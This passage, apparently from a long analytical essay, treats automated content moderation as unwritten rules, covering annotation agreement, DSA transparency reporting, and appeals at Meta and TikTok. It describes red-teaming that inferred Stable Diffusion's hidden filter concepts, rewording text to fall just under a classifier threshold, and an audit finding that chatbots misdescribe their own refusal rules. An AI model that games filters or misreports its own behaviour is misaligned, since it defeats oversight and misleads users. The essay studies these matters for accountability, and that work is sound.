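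The comparison between a classifier and Hart's scorer fails on the point Hart cared about most, whether the enforcer treats the text as binding on itself. A classifier's verdicts can depart from the text, but only the people who run it have an attitude toward the departure. If they look for departures and correct them, they are like the scorer in an ordinary game, and a bad verdict is a mistake. If they see nothing to correct, they are playing what Hart called "scorer's discretion", and the rule is whatever the classifier decides.

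These people also have more power than a judge. Meta writes the policy, runs the classifiers and created the Oversight Board. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its broader recommendations don't. Monteiro (2026) objects on these grounds to attempts to regulate platforms through procedures and reports, because such attempts address how platforms govern and ignore who governs.

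### When careful readers disagree

Calling a verdict an error assumes that the policy gives a right answer for that post, and the policy may not give one for the islanders joke.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes for labelling data. Descriptive annotation collects the annotators' own views, as a survey would, and their disagreements are part of the result. Prescriptive annotation has them all apply the one view set out in the guidelines. If they disagree, either somebody has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work. A company that wants to enforce its policy needs prescriptive labels, but most dataset creators have never chosen between the two.

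To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
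| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the agreement observed and Pₑ is the agreement one would expect if annotators used each label as often as they did but at random. For the group that gave its personal feelings, P was 0.739 and κ was 0.20, which puts Pₑ at about 0.67. Chance alone would have produced agreement of 67%, so 74% is a poor result.

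People given a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who reported their feelings. This is a problem for any platform that publishes a paragraph about hate but keeps its guidelines private, because the paragraph may settle very little. The guidelines settle much more, so users have often never seen the standard that makes a doubtful verdict an error. Perspective's raters, who had a brief definition and eight examples, were probably closer to the group with the short definition.

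Annotators agree partly because guidelines tell them how to label, so twenty people who consistently apply a bad instruction will agree with one another. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines can disregard minority views if the people who write them don't involve those affected. Guidelines also have gaps, which annotators can fill only with their own judgement.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, help explain why some of these disagreements persist. They use the term "construct" for an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) counts the toxicity of language as another. Researchers have to infer a construct from things they can observe, and the measure they build may not match it.

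Sometimes the mismatch is plainly an error. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received within a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. The error is easy to recognize because everyone knows what a monthly wage is.

Other constructs are essentially contested, meaning that people understand them in several, sometimes conflicting, ways. Jacobs and Wallach give fairness as their example, and hate seems to be another. If one classifier flags the islanders joke and another doesn't, the first may be measuring contempt for any group and the second contempt for groups with a history of persecution. If both are accurate, the dispute is about values. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about these values openly, because presenting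 such disputes as technical questions makes it harder for those most affected to take part.

A classifier can still be wrong. Hardly anyone who read the newspaper's policy would remove the sentence about the Jewish baker, whatever they thought of the islanders joke. A researcher can also demonstrate a systematic error without deciding the right verdict on any particular post. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges, includes a test called discriminant validity. It checks whether a measurement is also picking up something other than the intended construct. If replacing "straight" with "gay" raises the toxicity score of one harmless sentence after another, people with very different ideas of toxicity can agree that the score is picking up something else.

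### Four tests for an unwritten rule

Several people may apply a policy independently and agree that a classifier keeps misjudging a certain kind of post. It is reasonable to call that error an unwritten rule if it is general, stable, known to the operator and left in place. Each condition leaves evidence that people can look for.

An error is general if a researcher can state it in a sentence and use that sentence to predict verdicts on new texts. Unrelated odd verdicts fail this test. An error is stable if it persists when the researcher repeats the queries months later, or when the engineers retrain the model. An error that disappears when they retrain with a new random seed was an accident of a single model, even though it still blocked people's posts.

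An operator knows about an error once its own tests, its users' appeals or a published audit have identified the pattern. If the pattern continues long afterward and the operator hasn't seriously tried to fix it, the operator has left it in place. Adding training examples, changing the threshold or having people review the affected posts would count as trying, even if the fix only partly worked. Jigsaw's work on identity terms is a reason to call its classifier's error on those terms a mistake, although some of the error remained.

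People could learn and follow a pattern that is general and stable. An operator who knows about the pattern and does nothing is responsible for it. That knowledge and inaction are also the best available evidence on Hart's question of whether the people in charge treat departures from the text as wrong.

Douek's argument supports, up to a point, an operator's defence that it knowingly accepted its classifier's errors because any other setting would do more harm. An operator that expects to flag 2% of allowed posts, but doesn't know which, has accepted an error rate. Once it learns that most of those posts are in one dialect, it is also deciding whose posts will be wrongly flagged, and it owes speakers of that dialect the same justification it would owe them for a written rule.

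The test of knowledge has a loophole, since an operator can remain ignorant by never checking. A fairer test would also count whatever an ordinary check would have revealed. Researchers have been publishing evidence about identity terms since 2018, so a company that sells a toxicity classifier in 2026 can hardly claim to be surprised.

Facebook's ban on advertisements for face masks, which Douek describes, is a good test case because the answer isn't obvious. Facebook announced the ban on medical masks on 6 March 2020 to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. On 5 April, the New York Times reported that the company's automated systems were hampering volunteers who sewed masks by hand for medical workers. On 10 June, Facebook scaled back the ban to let people promote non-medical masks.

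Facebook knew about the problem by 5 April at the latest. The pattern also seems fairly general, since it can be described in one sentence: the systems treated volunteers' home-made masks like medical masks for sale. But the evidence comes from news reports, not tests on new posts. The systems also weren't blocking everything about masks, since BuzzFeed News found that scammers' mask ads were still getting through. It is less clear that the error was stable or that Facebook left it in place. The ban continued for nine weeks after the Times article, but the reports don't establish how many volunteers the systems were still blocking by the end.

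The systems may also have applied the ban correctly. A hand-sewn mask for a nurse might count as a medical mask, in which case the ban itself was badly drafted. Facebook's decision to change the written rule fits that reading, although the company attributed the change to new official advice on masks. The volunteers were probably affected by a known error or a vague ban, and there is too little evidence to show an unwritten rule.

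Later that year, Facebook deliberately became more lenient towards insults about men. This case is much easier to classify, because nobody at the company could have called the result a mistake.

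## Who can find out where the boundary lies?

Nobody can show that a systematic error has become an unwritten rule without evidence about a classifier's verdicts, and some people can see far more of that evidence than others. Suppose the newspaper's classifier removes a reader's comment saying that her grandmother was deaf, Jewish and the best baker in town. The table compares what four parties can learn about the boundary the comment crossed.

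| Party | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | The weights, threshold, training labels, scores, removed posts and appeals | A statement of the rule that the model applies |
| An outside researcher | Verdicts on texts they submit, and posts that stayed up | Removed posts, training labels and often the threshold |
| A regulator | Company reports, outside audits and the internal data it demands | Errors that nobody has measured |
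| An affected user | Their own post and the reason the company gives | The score, and what happened to similar posts |

It may seem odd that the operator can't see the rule, since it has the whole model.

### Why the operator has to test cases too

The operators of some simple filters can read the rule. A filter might add 0.5 points for "vermin" and 0.4 for "idiot", and block any comment that reaches 0.8. Anyone who has these numbers can work out which comments the filter blocks.

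The operator of a neural network has no list in which to look up a word's effect, because that effect depends on the rest of the sentence. In the invented test with the piano teacher, replacing "straight" with "gay" raised the score by 0.53 in a harmless sentence and by 0.02 in an abusive one.

The operator can quickly compute the score of any single text. To state the rule, it would need a short description of all the texts that score above the threshold, and such a description may not exist. It can't list those texts either. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word sequences, and a computer that scored a billion every second would need more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe to score them all. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many to list. Keydar and colleagues describe language models used for moderation as applying "rules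 by the millions", and warn that companies have adopted them faster than people can monitor them.

So the operator has to test cases, as an outsider does, but it can also read removed comments, look for the cause of an error in the training labels, and retrain the model with another random seed to see whether the error persists. These checks help only if somebody does them. If nobody at the newspaper has checked comments that mention Jewish people, its staff may know less about this error than the reader whose comment they removed.

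### Querying a service, and what remains when it closes

Outsiders can send texts to a commercial classifier and study the scores, as researchers did in the template tests and the 2025 audit of five services. This reveals only the patterns that somebody thinks to test. The scores alone also don't reveal the rule that a site enforces, because a site that uses the classifier may have its own threshold and human reviewers. Many social networks offer no way to query their internal classifiers, so a researcher would have to post test sentences, some of them abusive, where real people could read them.

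A supplier can also change or withdraw the service. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues sent Perspective 6.2 million texts from 77 public datasets and saved scores for the 5.9 million that it could process. They recorded the time of each query because Perspective doesn't disclose which version of its model produced a score. To protect privacy and respect the datasets' licences, they published the scores without the texts, so researchers have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available.

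The archive covers nearly 90,000 template sentences from Jigsaw's early work on identity terms, so people will still be able to compare how Perspective scored those terms. After 31 December 2026, they won't be able to score new sentences. An islander who wants to know whether Perspective penalised "thieving gull" will find out only if the phrase is in one of the 77 datasets. Llewellyn's lawyers also worked from past decisions, but they could bring new cases.

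### Open weights and seventeen hidden concepts

If a developer publishes a classifier's weights, anyone can keep a copy, query it without limit and examine its internal calculations. Outsiders then have roughly the same access as the operator, except to the training labels and the removed posts. For policy-in-prompt classifiers, however, the weights only partly determine the verdict, so a platform that says it uses Google's ShieldGemma has disclosed little unless it also publishes its prompt and threshold. Hartmann and colleagues point out that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

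Stable Diffusion, an image generator Stability AI released to the public in 2022, came with a safety filter whose code anyone could read. The filter turned each new picture into a list of numbers and compared it with 17 stored lists, each representing a forbidden concept. If the picture was too similar to one of them, the user got a black image. The developers published the 17 lists but not the words they stood for. natolambert's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, an addition to the documentation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says the concepts are "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter".

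Outsiders inferred the concepts anyway and published their findings in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). They found that the filter targeted sexual content but ignored violence and gore, according to *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022). In the second paper's own test, the filter blacked out 4,620 pictures, or 1.76% of the total. It wrongly blocked some pictures for the term "system clock" and let some sexual images through.

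Someone building a children's app could have read all of the Stable Diffusion filter's code without learning that it did nothing about gore. This differs from Perspective's case, because the filter's makers presumably started with 17 concepts in words and chose not to publish them. Publishing them would have told developers what the filter was meant to block, but they would still have had to test it to find out which pictures it blocked.

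### Highlighting the words that mattered

Some tools explain a verdict by marking the words that influenced it most. One is SHAP, the word-hiding method from the 2025 audit. A ten-word comment has 1,024 possible combinations of hidden and visible words, and each added word doubles that number, so the tools usually test only a sample for longer texts.

These explanations can be correct about one comment and misleading about the next. Suppose the islanders joke scores 0.05 with both "typical" and "islanders" hidden, 0.10 with either word visible, and 0.74 with both. SHAP averages what a word adds on its own and what it adds when the other word is already there:

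credit for "islanders" = ½ × (0.10 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.74 − 0.10) = 0.345.

"Typical" gets the same credit, and the two words together account for the whole rise of 0.69, so the arithmetic is right. But a reader who sees "islanders" highlighted might conclude that the classifier penalises any mention of islanders, when it is reacting almost entirely to the combination of the two words. The reader would have to test other sentences about islanders to discover this.

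### Asking the model for its own rule

An investigator can ask a language model what it refuses to do. Mittal (2026) tested how far such answers can be trusted. The April 2026 audit, *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, examined chatbots' refusals of harmful requests. Like a classifier's verdicts, these refusals follow a boundary that comes from training and that nobody has fully written down.

Mittal asked four models how they handle 45 categories of request, such as hate speech and copyright infringement. For each category, the model had to state its default response, when it would refuse or comply, whether the framing of a request mattered, and its policy in one sentence. DeepSeek-V3.1 then sorted the stated policies into types. An absolute rule allows no exceptions, a conditional rule names some, and an adaptive rule also varies with framing, such as when the request is for fiction. Mittal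 classed an answer as opaque if it was too vague to test.

In fresh conversations, Mittal then gave each model 11,874 prompts without showing it the rules it had stated, which made 47,496 observations in all. Of each model's prompts, 450 were plainly harmful and 9,000 were rewordings of those in slang, misspelled text, other languages and so on. The rest came from two sets that mostly test whether models refuse harmless requests. The consistency score for a category is

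consistency = (prompts where the model did what its rule predicted) / (prompts where its rule made a definite prediction),

and a model's overall score is the average over the categories with a testable rule.

| Model | Absolute rules | Opaque answers | Consistency | Refused harmful prompts | Refused reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 0 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 0 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
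| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 45 | 0 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 13 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |

Most violations came from models that had claimed to refuse everything in a category. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated an absolute rule against religious proselytising, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked and broke the rule on all ten prompts that tested it. The four models gave the same type of rule for only 5 of the 45 categories.

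OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, was by far the most consistent, but it gave no usable rule for 29% of the categories. On hate speech, it replied only, "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." When Mittal lowered the scores to account for opaque answers, its score fell to 0.568, barely above GPT-4.1's.

The low scores don't all reflect false self-descriptions. Mittal concedes that the questions may have pushed models towards more absolute claims. Reworded prompts outnumbered the originals by 20 to 1, so the scores also depend heavily on whether a model still refuses when a request is translated or put into slang. The paper describes DeepSeek-V3.1 as a judge from outside the group, although it was one of the four models tested. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 86.7% of DeepSeek's classifications.

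Mittal also accessed all four models through Microsoft's Azure service, which has its own content filter. When that filter blocked a prompt before it reached o4-mini, the audit counted the block as a refusal by o4-mini. Part of the boundary in the table may therefore come from a separate classifier that o4-mini could hardly have described.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may describe their own rules more accurately. But an investigator would have to test that too, so a model's account of its rule is best treated as a guess to check against cases.

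### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies to disclose some of what they can see. Under Article 15, a service that moderates content automatically must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Another article requires the largest platforms to break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Since July 2025, a standard template has also included fields for precision, recall and the method used to measure them.

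*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports to use the template, which eight large platforms published for the second half of 2025. The table gives some of the figures the platforms reported, where 1 is perfect.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
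| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| X | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.9996 |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure when violations are rare. If 10,000 of a million posts break the policy, a system that removes nothing is 99% accurate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) raised this objection in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, before the template existed. They added that the law doesn't specify which dataset to use or whose judgement counts as correct.

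Taken literally, YouTube's recall means that its classifiers find 15 of every 10,000 violations in users' content. But Google may well have counted something different from the other companies, so we can't tell from the column which platform misses the most.

Companies can also choose a definition of accuracy that flatters them. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) explains that the template lets a company count a decision as accurate unless a complaint overturned it. The company could then raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer complaints, without changing the classifier. The law also doesn't require companies to set a target for error rates in advance, so a platform can't be shown to have missed one.

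Even reliable averages wouldn't show where the boundary lies. Facebook's precision would be 0.96 whether its wrongful removals were scattered at random or all in one dialect. The breakdown by language might reveal some systematic errors, but only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages.

### Reasons without the posts

Article 17 requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and to say whether they used automated means. Platforms also send these statements to a public database. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million of them from the eight platforms for the same six months. The statements contain only metadata, such as the content type and the general ground for the decision, so nobody can compare a decision with the post it concerned. Earlier, *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found that platforms relied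 heavily on vague categories, and concluded that they could meet the formal requirements while revealing little.

The database also conflicts with the platforms' own reports. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative, but the database contains about 170,000. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues can't say which source is right, since the companies may have counted differently.

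A statement of reasons might tell the reader who wrote about her grandmother that software removed her comment under the policy on hate. It wouldn't tell her that the word "Jewish" had raised the comment's score, and the company may not know this either.

### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms and search engines. They can ask the company for publicly accessible data, or apply through a national regulator for non-public data. The first right dates from 2023 and the second from October 2025, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026). Both are for research into systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights.

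Researchers can look for missed violations among posts that stayed up, as Singh and colleagues did on Bluesky, but wrongly removed posts are no longer public. To study these false positives on a real platform, researchers need non-public data.

Even public data have been hard to get. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the Commission found X had accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one research group access before the Hungarian elections. In July the Commission accepted X's promise of free and generous access, but Samuel (2026) warns in *X's Data Access Remedies* that researchers will have to apply and see whether X keeps that promise.

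Access to non-public data is newer, and most of the companies involved answer to the Irish regulator. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a 2026 law firm briefing, reported that the regulator had not yet ordered any company to provide such data. By September, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. The DSA also never defines "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, finds that companies read the word narrowly, as aggregated and predefined datasets. A study of the boundary would need individual removed posts with their scores, which this reading leaves out.

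Regulators can demand more than researchers can, including explanations of how a company's algorithms work. They also receive yearly risk assessments and outside audits. These documents are public, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found them so long and legalistic that their publication built an AI tool to search them.

### Does the law reach chatbots?

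In a press release of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT is the first chatbot in the Act's strictest tier, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations, which include outside audits and access for researchers.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the obligations in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Many conversations never involve a web search. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system", and that the risk assessment gives outsiders a way to examine the model's training and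 design.

Some of these articles apply to chatbots better than others. Vetted researchers could request internal data about refusals if they connect the refusals to a systemic risk. The right to public data is less useful because most conversations are private. Article 17 concerns restrictions on content that users provide, so it is doubtful that OpenAI must give a statement of reasons when ChatGPT declines to answer a question.

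### Does disclosure help people evade the filter?

Operators argue that publishing a boundary teaches people how to get around it. A harasser who could see exact scores and knew the newspaper's threshold was 0.80 could reword an insult until it scored 0.79. Software can automate this rewording, much as Saglam and Kalogerias automated the search for answers with low moderation scores. The argument is strongest for filters against weapons instructions or child abuse, where a single miss can do great harm.

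One reply is that determined people learn the boundary anyway. Facebook users who wrote "wipipo" had worked out which word to avoid just from seeing what was removed. Someone with fifty disposable accounts can test the boundary many more times than someone with one account and a reputation to protect, so secrecy may disadvantage ordinary users more than abusers.

Secrecy also hides a filter's faults from the people who depend on it. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* argues that the missing documentation kept developers from assessing the risks and adding protections of their own. It also warns that hidden concepts could be used for censorship. If one of the 17 lists of numbers had represented a protest symbol, people reading the code could not easily have noticed. A user in the Hugging Face discussion asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected, so that people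 could tell whether it was hiding too much or too little.

Such hints would not have helped evaders much, since they could discover that the filter ignored gore by requesting one gory picture. Error rates by dialect would not help them much either. Exact scores and thresholds are more useful for evasion, which is a reason to give them only to vetted researchers under confidentiality rules, but not to withhold them from everyone.

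## Who can contest a verdict, and does winning change the rule?

The reader who wrote about her grandmother can complain about the removal of her comment without knowing its score. If she wins, the newspaper puts the comment back, but it can do so without correcting the classifier's boundary. The classifier then still scores her comment at 0.84 and may later block another reader's sentence about a Jewish dentist.

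### The path of an appeal

Once the reader appeals, a person or a program has to review the comment again. If the newspaper runs it through the same classifier, it scores 0.84 again, which is still above the 0.80 threshold, so the appeal fails.

In 2023, during the war in Gaza, Meta temporarily lowered its classifiers' thresholds for posts from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* reports that Meta's system removed a video about a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital and rejected the user's appeal, both on the basis of a classifier score and without human review.

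A human reviewer can use information that the classifier never had. On the Board's advice, Meta began letting users explain what they meant when they appealed against a hate speech removal. It received more than seven million such appeals in February 2024, and eight in ten of the users added an explanation. Of those, one in three said the post was a joke, and one in five said it was meant to raise awareness. An explanation may win the appeal, but it won't help a classifier whose only input is the post. If a friend's joke and a stranger's insult use the same words, retraining on both outcomes gives the model contradictory labels for the same text.

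Suppose a reviewer at the newspaper restores the comment about the grandmother. To change what happens to similar comments, she has to report her decision to the people who run the classifier, and they have to retrain it, change the threshold or send such comments to a person.

A single successful appeal has little effect on retraining. If the training data contain 40 comments with the word "Jewish", 30 of them labelled hateful, adding the restored comment lowers the hateful share from 75% to 73%. The share would fall below half only after 21 such comments were added. OpenAI used thousands of artificial examples to address a similar error.

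### The breast cancer pictures

One appeal that did change a detection system began in Brazil. In October 2020, a user posted a picture on Instagram for a breast cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples, and a nudity classifier removed the post. Facebook, as Meta was then called, generally banned uncovered nipples, but its written policy explicitly allowed them for breast cancer awareness.

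The user appealed to Facebook and then to the Oversight Board. Facebook restored the picture in early December, after the Board had chosen the case, and called the removal a mistake. It had learned of the mistake only through the Board's process, and by then the October campaign was over.

Facebook asked the Oversight Board to drop the case because the company and the user now agreed. According to the Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Facebook also argued that it did not matter whether software or a person had made the decision, and that the Board should focus on "the outcome of enforcement, and not the method."

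Holmes's bad man would have been satisfied once his picture was restored, but the method determines what happens to the next person who posts a similar picture. The Board refused to drop the case, partly because Facebook could otherwise have avoided review of any error by correcting it once the Board took an interest.

The Board also wrote that when removal is fully automatic, the content policies are "essentially embedded into code" and may be inseparable from it. Taken literally, this is close to the strong realist claim. Yet the Board then found that the removal broke Facebook's own Community Standards, which required treating the written policy as separate from the code.

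In January 2021 the Board overturned the removal. It recommended that Facebook tell users when software had acted against them, let them appeal to a person, and regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals. It also asked Facebook to publish how many automated removals human reviewers reversed, and to improve its detection of text in pictures.

The Board had said that the software failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese, but Facebook replied that the words weren't the problem. It said that some people add "breast cancer" to prohibited pictures to confuse the system, so the system couldn't allow everything with that phrase. The system also had few genuine awareness posts to learn from compared with the amount of prohibited nudity. If Facebook was right, better text recognition alone wouldn't have prevented the picture's removal.

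Meta changed both the written policy and its enforcement. It added breast cancer awareness to Instagram's guidelines, which hadn't mentioned it, and in July 2021 it improved how it identified the subject from a post's text. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, in 30 days of early 2023 this helped send human reviewers an additional 2,500 items that the software would previously have removed. This is good evidence that one case can change the enforced rule, but Meta doesn't say how many of those items its reviewers allowed, or how many awareness posts the software still removed.

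### Two hundred and ten wins against one cartoon

Many users can also win the same argument without changing anything for the next user. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a man. Meta removed it sixteen months later because a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to one of the company's "banks" of prohibited pictures. Software converts each picture in a bank into a string of data, called a hash, and uses it to find and remove copies.

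The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that 215 people appealed against removals of the cartoon, and Meta's reviewers sided with 210 of them. The picture nevertheless stayed in Meta's bank of prohibited images, so the software went on treating it as prohibited. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but they still hadn't removed the picture from the bank about a month later, when the Board took up the case.

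A bank is much simpler than a classifier because it matches only copies of stored pictures. Meta could have corrected this error by deleting one entry. A classifier that wrongly removes comments about Jewish grandmothers has no entry to delete, and the comments all differ, so someone has to notice what the successful appeals have in common.

Meta has since described ways of connecting appeals to its banks. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in 2023, Meta says that some teams use an "appeals circuit breaker". It pauses enforcement against a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, if a large enough share of appeals succeed, so that reviewers can look at the entry again. Meta expected more teams to adopt it. The company declined to publish error rates for its banks, saying that one component's errors would give an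 incomplete picture of the whole system.

### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to do this only where the new systems consistently did better than its current methods. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

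In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta said that its written policy would stay the same: "The only thing changing is the way we enforce these policies."

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that the company wanted to pass 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The newspaper also reported expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed the argument about cost and said that in its tests, the language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and caught 10% more violations.

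Some Meta employees describe the results very differently. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) summarises anonymous interviews that the Guardian published on 25 November. The employees said Meta had cut some moderation teams to a half or a third of their former size, and one called them "skeleton teams". They said the software often misunderstands context, especially outside English, and its speed spreads each error to more users. They also said users now find it much harder to reach someone who can reverse a decision, even if they know somebody at the company.

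The staff can't always explain a decision either. In Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's report, an employee says that thousands of constantly changing factors affect how the systems classify and rank posts. The systems combine language models with older algorithms, so an employee who wants to correct an error may struggle to find which part caused it.

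Meta's figures and its employees' complaints could both be accurate. Suppose human reviewers wrongly decide 10% of cases in every language, while the new system wrongly decides 8% in English, which makes up 90% of cases, and 15% in other languages. Its average error rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the human rate, but speakers of other languages face 50% more mistakes. Even with a 13% lower error rate, the system would make more mistakes in total than people did if it decided about 15% more cases. Infobae found no account of how Meta ran its tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

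Outside counts are also hard to interpret. Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026, 514 of them on Meta's platforms. Arab48 attributes all 657 to Meta. The group had recorded 210 on Meta's platforms in all of 2025. The rise may partly reflect more people reporting incidents to the group, and some removals had other causes. For example, Meta says most of the account removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules.

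### Appeals that fail until somebody important asks

Meta says that people make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta told her that it would delete the accounts for fraud and deception. Meta never said which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck. A week after she appealed, Meta rejected the appeal and told her that she couldn't request another review.

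*Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells cases from a New York Times report of 21 July, including that of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth in New York. Hackers took over her accounts, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but got nowhere until the newspaper intervened.

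A Meta spokesman replied that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. The cases are therefore poor evidence against the new language models, but better evidence about the appeals, which failed regardless of which tool made the original mistake.

Joel Glaser, who heads an association of public radio stations in Minnesota, had to scan his face to appeal his Facebook ban and had no chance to explain anything. FOX 9's *Facebook bans Minnesota radio exec after AI flags news posts* reports that Facebook emailed him two hours later to say it would review his information, then emailed again one minute after that to say he had lost. It is hard to imagine a careful human review in that minute, but the first email may have gone out late, so the timing doesn't prove that nobody looked. The state's attorney general has taken up his case.

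In spring 2026 TikTok removed a video in which a member of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, told viewers how to avoid misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. An automated system had flagged it for "violent and criminal behaviour". Full Fact appealed and lost. TikTok lifted the penalty on the charity's account only after Full Fact completed a quiz about the guidelines, and the video stayed down. Full Fact asked in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2 April 2026) whether a person had ever watched the video. By 7 April TikTok had restored it and admitted a moderation error.

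The publicity probably helped, though the order of events doesn't prove it. Full Fact suspects that the system reacted to keywords or themes. TikTok's correction doesn't show whether that is right, or whether TikTok would now treat a similar video differently. News reports also overrepresent appeals that needed outside help, because ordinary successful appeals aren't newsworthy.

People who want a post removed sometimes need connections too. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user who posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed the threats only after she complained to employees she knew. The Board upheld the ban. This was its first decision on an account ban, and it could rule only because Meta had referred the case, since users can't bring such appeals to the Board themselves. The case drew more than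 750 public comments, many from people who had lost accounts, which suggests that users want to be able to appeal bans to the Board. The Board recommended letting users give written reasons for an appeal and prioritizing human review in borderline cases.

### What European law requires

Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to contest an online platform's decision through a free complaints system, which the platform must keep open to them for at least six months after the decision. The platform must give a reasoned answer and, if the complaint shows that the decision was unfounded, reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of these complaints, which may not be decided "solely on the basis of automated means", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

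A platform can still use software to sort complaints and suggest answers. The article sets no minimum time for a person to spend on each complaint, so an employee who approves a hundred suggested answers an hour might satisfy its wording but not its purpose.

Article 21 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lets users take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The body charges users little or nothing and normally has 90 days to decide. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The platform has to take part in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding solution. The Oversight Board can, but only in the few cases it chooses to hear.

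The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so they could presumably have gone to one of these bodies even after Meta had ruled out reviewing the decision again. Article 20 required Meta to tell them about this option. The reader with the Jewish grandmother may have no such right, because the Act's preamble gives a newspaper's comment section as an example of a minor feature that doesn't make a service an online platform.

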